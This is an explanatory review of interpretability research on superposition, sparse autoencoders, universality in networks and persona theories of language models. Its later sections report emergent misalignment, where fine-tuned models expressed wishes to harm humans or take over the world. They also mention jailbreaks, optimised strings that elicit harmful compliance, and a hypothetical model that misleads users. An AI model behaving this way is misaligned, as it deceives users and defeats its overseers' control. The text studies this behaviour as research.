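All this shows that superposition is possible in a large network. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, although researchers often cite such neurons as evidence that it actually happens. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. For this reason, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines superposition by how feature directions overlap and whether each feature can be recovered. Barez and colleagues add that neurons can come to respond to several features even when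 there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. They still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Looking for the features

In the toy model, researchers choose the features and can read their directions from W. In a language model, they have only the activations h, so they use a sparse autoencoder to estimate the features' directions and strengths. Its dictionary D stands in for W, and its list of strengths z stands in for x. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, traces this line of work to the toy models and to the difficulty of interpreting language models neuron by neuron.

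The dictionaries contain entries that people can recognise, including some for particular days, months and years. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found far more structure in them than chance would produce. They also found that the entries active on an arbitrary sentence often lack a clear explanation, especially when they are only weakly active.

Two common faults are splitting and absorption. In splitting, several narrow entries replace one general feature, for example when "punctuation" becomes separate entries for commas and full stops. In absorption, a narrow entry takes over part of a general one, so the general entry is inactive in cases where it should be active.

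Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "plural" and "about keys" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text has both properties. An autoencoder with an entry for each uses both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with one entry for the combined direction uses it at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combined entry. The "plural" entry is then inactive on texts about keys.

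The two directions in this example don't overlap, so absorption could occur in a network without superposition. Absorption is a flaw in the interpretability tool and isn't evidence against the theory.

The usual quality scores may not reveal such faults. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. High scores are therefore weak evidence here, as they were with random networks.

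### Days of the week

Concepts that do not fit on a single direction challenge the theory more directly. If a model placed the days of the week along a line from Monday to Sunday, these two neighbouring days would be furthest apart, and "two days after Saturday" would be past the end of the line. A circle avoids both problems because each day is one seventh of a turn from the next, and adding two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn.

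Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for multi-dimensional features. An autoencoder is unlikely to represent a circle with just two dictionary entries, because the sparsity penalty favours many entries that each cover a small part of the circle. So they grouped entries with similar directions and examined each group. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

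GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", even though it represents the days of the week in a circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better with months. Engels and colleagues intervened on these two models by moving the starting day to another day's position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt that started with that other day.

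The horizontal and vertical coordinates of points on a circle do not vary independently, and neither means anything alone, which is a reason not to treat them as two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis so that each feature can occupy its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) similarly treats superposition as the addition of concepts that may each have their own geometry.

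The revision keeps the central claim that features add together and share space, but no longer requires every feature to be a single direction. How often this matters is uncertain, because Engels and colleagues found few interpretable exceptions and could not tell whether others were rare or their method had missed them.

The circle itself may be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B:

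- The time of day moved a day's representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size.
- Moving the representation around the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for an event. Moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.
- Steering around the circle in an early layer changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change between days.
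- In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, representations clustered at the seven days and left the spaces between them empty.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Most of the variation with time of day lies in other directions. The days are still in calendar order in a plane, so this finding does not restore the original one-dimensional picture. But it is a reason not to assume that every point on a fitted shape is a meaningful value.

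### Detecting harmful intent

Sparse autoencoders would be useful despite some faults if they helped with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested them on a safety-relevant task, detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations. Some requests included a jailbreak, meaning text designed to make the model comply with something it would normally refuse. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks.

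They expected autoencoders to do well on the new examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful entries should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The results were disappointing:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Almost perfect, including on the new examples |
| One autoencoder entry | Failed to fit even the training examples |
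| About 20 autoencoder entries | Fitted the training examples, but did distinctly worse on the new ones |

Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse on the new examples than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information.

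The entries did help the team find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports that simpler methods can find similar problems. The study tested probes under difficult conditions, including scarce data and incorrect labels, and found that adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, though they still expected the tool to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

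There are two objections to reading too much into this result. Marks argues that even an autoencoder that decomposed the activations perfectly might not produce detectors that work better on new examples. On this view, the experiment tested whether detectors improve when they rely on a few concepts, not whether the autoencoder found the right ones. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that tests with clean, well-labelled data may underestimate how well autoencoders perform in real use. This objection is less persuasive here, because Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the datasets and jailbreaks.

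The linear probe's success is mildly encouraging for the theory itself, since a single direction was enough to detect harmful intent even in unfamiliar examples. But it does not show that "harmful intent" is one of the model's own features. Smith and colleagues suggest that the direction may combine many concepts, or that the model does have the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* makes the related point that autoencoders might capture the model's own concepts faithfully and still miss the ones people care about.

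These explanations are hard to choose between because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the dictionary. The theory also lacks a clear definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked with one they called slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a set of "true concepts" exists.

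The negative results are therefore mainly evidence against the method used to find features. But if every failed search could be blamed on the method, the theory would be too hard to refute, so it needs predictions that can be tested without first finding the features.

### A scaling law from overlapping directions

Liu and colleagues derived such a prediction about how a model's error falls as its width m increases. They made some features in the toy model more common than others and adjusted weight decay, a training setting, to control how much the directions overlapped.

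With little superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). The exponent depends on the data, as in several other explanations of scaling laws. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%.

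With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the error comes from interference:

1. Suppose only feature j is present, at strength 1. The reading for an absent feature i is about wᵢ · wⱼ, the overlap between their directions.
2. The contribution to the squared error is therefore about (wᵢ · wⱼ)².
3. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√m, so its square is about 1/m.
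4. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it.

In the toy model, this result held for a wide range of feature frequencies. The exponent rose above 1 only when common features were much more frequent than rare ones, with α above about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as predicted. To find the exponent for the loss, they fitted L = E + C/m^a, the usual scaling-law formula with width m in place of the number of weights. E again does not depend on size. They also inferred an exponent for the Chinchilla models from an earlier scaling study. There, the loss fell as the number of weights to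 the power −0.35, and the number of weights grew as width to the power 2.52, which gives a = 0.35 × 2.52 ≈ 0.88.

| | Exponent for width |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 |
| Four model families | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

This is a good result for such a simple model, although both measurements are about two margins of error below the prediction. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width would leave 53% of the size-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%.

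The agreement about overlaps is weaker evidence than it may seem. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement does not show that training has arranged the tokens in any special way. The measurement is also of tokens in the output matrix, not of the abstract concepts in the middle layers that superposition was originally proposed to explain.

The derivation leaves out the transformer's layers. Liu and colleagues accept that processing in those layers must contribute to the loss, and suggest that this contribution falls at a similar rate in models of the usual shape. They expect a different pattern above about 70 billion weights, where developers have tended to add layers instead of width. They also do not explain why language models should have strong superposition, which is not automatic. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a toy network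 may represent all its features or leave some out, depending on the data and the width.

The derivation still includes a quantity inside the network that researchers can change, which an ordinary scaling law lacks. In the toy model, networks of the same width had lower loss when superposition was stronger. Liu and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. They cite nGPT, a design that fixes the lengths of its internal vectors and trains faster, but this is their interpretation of an existing result. A stricter test would vary the overlap between directions in a language model while keeping its width and training data the same.

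## Do different networks learn the same mechanisms?

Superposition is a theory about networks in general, but researchers usually trace a mechanism in a single network. If the mechanism doesn't recur in other networks, even a careful description of it may not help researchers understand them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as universality. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. In four image networks of different designs, they had found curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. A less obvious type of neuron, which responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, also recurred.

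Olah and colleagues illustrate why universality matters by imagining a world in which every species has completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there would have little reason to study cells in general. If universality were mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If it were true in the strongest sense, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

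It isn't always obvious whether two networks have learned the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are different features, even though they would respond to many of the same pictures. Two networks can also share a representation, meaning they arrange the same inputs in the same way, but use different algorithms. Or they can share an algorithm but implement it with different components and weights.

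### Adding on a circle

Much of the research on universality concerns modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Small networks can learn the task, and researchers can test them on every possible input.

The task first attracted attention because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer that had done this. It had learned to place numbers on circles and add their angles. For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, the method works as follows:

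1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, 360° ÷ 7 = 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine: (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. Add the angles A and B. The cosine of the sum is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.62, and the sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.78. These are the coordinates of 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°.
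3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The number 1 is at 51.4°, so it has the highest possible score, 1.

With one circle, the correct answer has only a small lead, because its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 2, each number is two sevenths of a turn from the next, so 1 has different neighbours. Adding the scores from both circles gives the correct answer a much larger lead:

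| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Nanda, Chan and colleagues also used this mechanism to explain grokking. The circles formed gradually in the weights before the network did well on new examples, and its performance on those examples jumped once training had removed the memorised answers.

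### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to learn the method above, the "clock" algorithm, while those with constant attention, which cannot multiply the inputs, learned a different one.

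In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the positions of the two inputs. For 3 and 5, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7°. This is half of 411.4°, so the network only has to double the angle, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication.

The disadvantage is that the average moves towards the centre of the circle when the inputs are far apart. The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(D/2)|, where D is the angle between the two inputs. These sums all have the answer 1, but their scores for that answer differ:

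| Sum (modulus 7, frequency 1) | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies to cover the pairs that each one handles badly. At frequency 2, for example, 2 and 6 are neighbours, so the score for 2 + 6 rises to 0.90.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by removing circles. With one circle left, the pizza network was right 32.8% of the time and failed on pairs at particular distances from each other. With three circles, the pizza network was right 91.4% of the time and the clock network was always right. For single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

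Changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circular representations. These results weaken the case for universality, because all the networks were trained on the same task and data.

These results also describe the networks' algorithms but not how the networks implement them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues verified the angle-doubling step by listing the MLP layer's outputs for every input, which showed what the layer computed but not how it did so.

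### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 4 when divided by 13.

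This exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 has none, but a network can do something similar with circles. A neuron that works at one frequency is active when the answer lies within a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. With a modulus of 7, a neuron at frequency 1 might narrow the answer to 0, 1 or 2, and one at frequency 2 might narrow it to 1, 4 or 5, which together leave only 1.

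The theory predicts that a network needs few frequencies, and that the number grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than 0.1 per frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound that implies 4 frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and 8 for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in the clock, pizza and MLP networks they trained. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks also preferred frequencies that matched exact remainders.

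These predictions make the abstract algorithm more than a restatement of the task, which matters because any two algorithms look alike if the description is vague enough. But the abstract algorithm doesn't specify whether the scores depend on the distance between the inputs, the property that distinguished clocks from pizzas. It therefore predicts less about any one network than the two narrower accounts do.

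In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several members of the same team compared the representations of clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the first MLP layer's neurons at a given frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm implies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock does not occur naturally in practice.

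This doesn't make the two networks identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured how strongly the score for the correct answer depended on the distance between the inputs, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. They found 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock. Both findings can be right if the networks start from similar discs and process them differently afterwards. MLPs that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps both positions separate. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so the two are related but contain different information.

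One-layer MLPs that receive each number as a separate input, without learned embeddings, use every available frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. MLPs with an extra layer or learned embeddings use only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

It is also uncertain how far the algorithm extends beyond modular addition. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had earlier proposed one algorithm for all group operations, which include modular addition and the reordering of lists. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the possibilities into classes. McCracken and colleagues can fit this mechanism into their scheme, but they have not tested the many operations between modular addition and reordering.

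### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a universal mechanism in language models. They help models continue repeated sequences such as A B C A B. The usual version needs at least two layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked induction heads during the training of transformers of many sizes. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed abruptly, early in training. In the same short period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The paper measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

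"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, the evidence was causal, because removing the heads removed much of the ability. In large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same point in training as in-context learning improved.

Later work makes the suggestion less plausible for larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt studied prompts where the model has to infer the task from a few solved examples. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Removing the function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing the induction heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training,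 which could explain why the two were hard to tell apart.

Induction heads are good evidence that an algorithm can recur across language models, even though the heads that carry it out differ between models. But a mechanism that recurs isn't necessarily important, and it may explain less of what larger models do.

### Do large models converge?

Researchers can also compare whole representations without identifying any mechanism. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

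A language model's activations and an image model's activations are lists of different lengths, so we can't compare them directly. Researchers instead show pictures to one model and the matching captions to the other, and check whether both models find the same items similar. Two common measures are:

- mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of each picture's ten closest pictures whose captions are also among the ten closest captions. If three of the ten match, the score for that picture is 0.3;
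- centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the numerical similarities between all pairs of items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can raise these scores. For completely unrelated representations, the expected CKA score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. The nearest-neighbour score is much less affected. With 1,024 items, its expected value is 10 ÷ 1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the number of dimensions. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

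To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They take a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the original score s into

(s − t) ÷ (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. Suppose, with invented figures, that a CKA score of 0.40 has a threshold of 0.35 and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.15 has a threshold of 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.08 and 0.13, which reverses their order.

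They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, and calculated how closely each measure followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear version) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points can be rotated to fit the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

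More capable models still matched each other more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks that matched in their whole arrangement of items would also match in their neighbourhoods.

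*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest total link length, then counts the links that the two trees share.

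On this measure too, agreement rose with the models' capability after correction. You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, with increasing strictness:

| Strictness | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| High | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

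The decline in scores is expected, since any stricter requirement lowers them. The increase with capability also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. Networks seem to converge on which items are related, but not on the distances between them.

The claim about global structure is less secure. The tree always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, so the measure is partly local. This may be one reason why its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was so high (0.968 across the 204 pairs).

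Neither study intervened on the networks, so their results are only about representations. Two models could both represent pictures of dogs as similar to one another, yet use completely different circuits to recognise a dog.

### Networks or data?

The evidence for universality is strongest for representations, mainly for their broad properties. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular arrangements of numbers as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. Whether networks learn the same algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe it, as the clock and pizza algorithms illustrate. The evidence is weakest for shared implementations, since even networks trained on the same small task can use different frequencies and process them differently.

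Some papers, including *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat such regularities as material for a physics-style theory of training. But networks might also be alike because their training data are alike.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that ordinary language models from different families represent numbers with the same dominant frequencies, and that their number embeddings are more similar across models than their embeddings of random pieces of words. This could mean that networks tend to learn the same useful structure for arithmetic.

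In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same frequencies, with patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, in every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and simple word embeddings. The frequencies also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved, so sharing them is weak evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

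A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Embeddings can contain the repeating pattern and still fail this test. For example, suppose each embedding is a single value, the last digit plus B times the rest of the number, so that 47 becomes 7 + 4B. If B is 0.01, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 7 and 7.99, and cut-off points separate all the digits. If B is 1, both 17 and 8 have the value 8, so no cut-off can separate them. The repeating pattern is present in both cases because the average value for each last digit is one higher than for the digit before.

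Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million weights on the same text and scored probes on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). Probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of recurrent network. They did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM's pattern at a period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM's score rose when the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it.

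They also changed the training text for the transformer:

| Change to the text | Repeating pattern | Probe results |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Strong |
| At most two numbers in each passage | Present | Much weaker for periods of 5 and 10 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | Present | Substantially weaker |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping the overall frequencies | Present | At chance |

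How often each number appears in the text is enough to produce the repeating pattern, but the more useful arrangement also depends on how numbers appear together and on the network's design. When Fu and colleagues trained networks only on addition, using numbers that each fitted into a single token, the resulting representation also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

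The circles for months may have a similar origin. Fu and colleagues cite work by Dhruva Karkada and others that found the same geometry in simple word embeddings and traced it to a symmetry in how often words occur together. Under this symmetry, how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

Agreement between commercial language models is hard to interpret because most are transformers and many learn from similar text. Agreement between image and language models is more informative, since their data take different forms. But captions describe the same things that pictures show, so the world they both depict could still be the common cause. That would fit the Platonic hypothesis, which attributes convergence to a shared reality, but the regularities would then be partly about the world and not only about networks.

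Brains offer a more distant comparison. Olah and colleagues note that biological vision is also thought to use curve detectors, but biologists already had that idea. The group would consider it extremely strong evidence for universality if researchers found an unfamiliar feature in an artificial network and then discovered it in a brain. Some neuroscientists suggested to them that neurons that compare fine and coarse detail might be such a feature. Even then, both systems would have learned from scenes with similar edges and textures, so researchers would still need to vary both the images and the networks to find out which was responsible for the match.

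## Can personas or a global workspace explain a model's behaviour?

A circuit for modular addition explains only one small task, but people who use or supervise chat assistants have broader questions, such as why a model lies to a user or what information it used before refusing a request. Two theories address such questions with terms from psychology. According to the first, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects one of them. According to the second, a small part of a model's activity works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious thought. Researchers have tested both theories by intervening on activations.

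### Starting from a concept

Research on circuits usually works upwards from components. In much of the work on personas, researchers instead start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the pattern of activity that corresponds to it. Andy Zou and colleagues named this top-down approach representation engineering in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since argued that it is better suited to complex systems.

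Persona vectors are a typical product of the approach. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Like the steering direction for plural verbs, a persona vector is the difference between two averages, one over responses that show the trait and one over responses that do not. Researchers can steer with the vector and monitor how strongly it is present while the model runs. One group built ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

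Anthropic introduced persona vectors as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Successful steering supports this kind of causal claim. But researchers can compute a vector for any trait they name, by subtracting the model's average activity when it doesn't show the trait from its average activity when it does. A working "evil" vector therefore doesn't show that the model represents evil as a single thing.

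### What the persona theory predicts

Developers train a chat assistant in two stages. Pre-training on books, websites and other documents produces a "base model" that predicts text. Post-training then adjusts this model's weights so that it replies as a helpful assistant.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network has to model the people in stories, speeches and forum discussions to predict what they will say next. On their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

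Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three possibilities, and that a training example shows the Assistant inserting a security flaw that the user did not request:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of inserting the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 40% |
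| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total of those products for all three characters. A malicious character would also do harm outside programming, so the bad behaviour should spread to unrelated topics. If the user had explicitly requested insecure code, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would barely change.

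Both effects occur. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also produced text expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world. This spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers kept the insecure code but changed the training prompts to request it, and found that emergent misalignment did not occur. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds output that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

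*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews the later work on emergent misalignment. Researchers have produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The effect differs from an ordinary jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

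The persona theory explains these results well, but it did not clearly predict them. Versions of the idea date back to at least 2022, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that it is original. However, they present emergent misalignment as a surprising result that their theory explains, and they wrote down the theory's predictions after that result.

### Characters inside the network

The theory also claims that post-training mostly reuses representations that the network formed in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tested this on GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations. They gave the name "toxic persona" to the dictionary entry that was most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the pre-training documents, this entry was most active on quotations from morally questionable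 characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that try to change the Assistant's character. According to Marks and colleagues, it can also suppress misaligned behaviour.

A group in Bonn has since obtained similar results in four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Fine-tuning on misaligned examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It also brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to near its original level.

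Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training. The 62% is the best case, however, so we can infer little from it about a typical feature.

Runjin Chen and colleagues found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training could all shift a model along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that training works somewhat like a prompt, by changing which character the model simulates. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis" in the activations, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. The same axis existed in the base models, before they were trained to be assistants.

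### A character or a direction?

These experiments found directions that affect many behaviours, which is already useful for a mid-level theory, but it is less clear that the directions represent characters.

A simpler explanation is that the network has a general direction for harmful content, and fine-tuning strengthens it because this is an easy way to fit the training examples. Some evidence supports this. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single "rank-1 adapter", a small addition to the weights that can only add one fixed direction, in an amount that depends on the input. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and they found no strong example.

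The OpenAI researchers preferred "persona" to "trait" because their entry was consistently related to scenarios with distinct characters. The features Vetter and colleagues list, such as sarcasm and deception, seem more like traits. The archaic bird names are better evidence for characters. The names are harmless, so a harmfulness direction cannot explain why they would affect the number of states the model gives. A nineteenth-century writer would have used the old names and also counted 38 states.

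The theory is less helpful for predicting where misalignment will appear, because the claim that the Assistant has become malicious does not specify which questions will elicit malicious answers. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varied across evaluation questions, and that activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it.

The persona theory may also be able to accommodate almost any behaviour. Chat models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes a meaningless string found by optimisation. Neither behaviour is like that of a human character. Marks and colleagues attribute both to limitations that make the network simulate the Assistant badly. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as a fault in the simulation,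 behaviour alone can hardly refute it.

Internals matter more for a question that Marks and colleagues leave open, which is whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. They describe a range of views:

- on the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters;
- on the "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses between characters and can pursue a goal that none of them has;
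- on the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant.

They give an example of how a router could deceive people. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 only for these questions. In the second case no character is lying, but the user is still misled. The two models could give identical answers, so someone would have to examine their internals to tell them apart.

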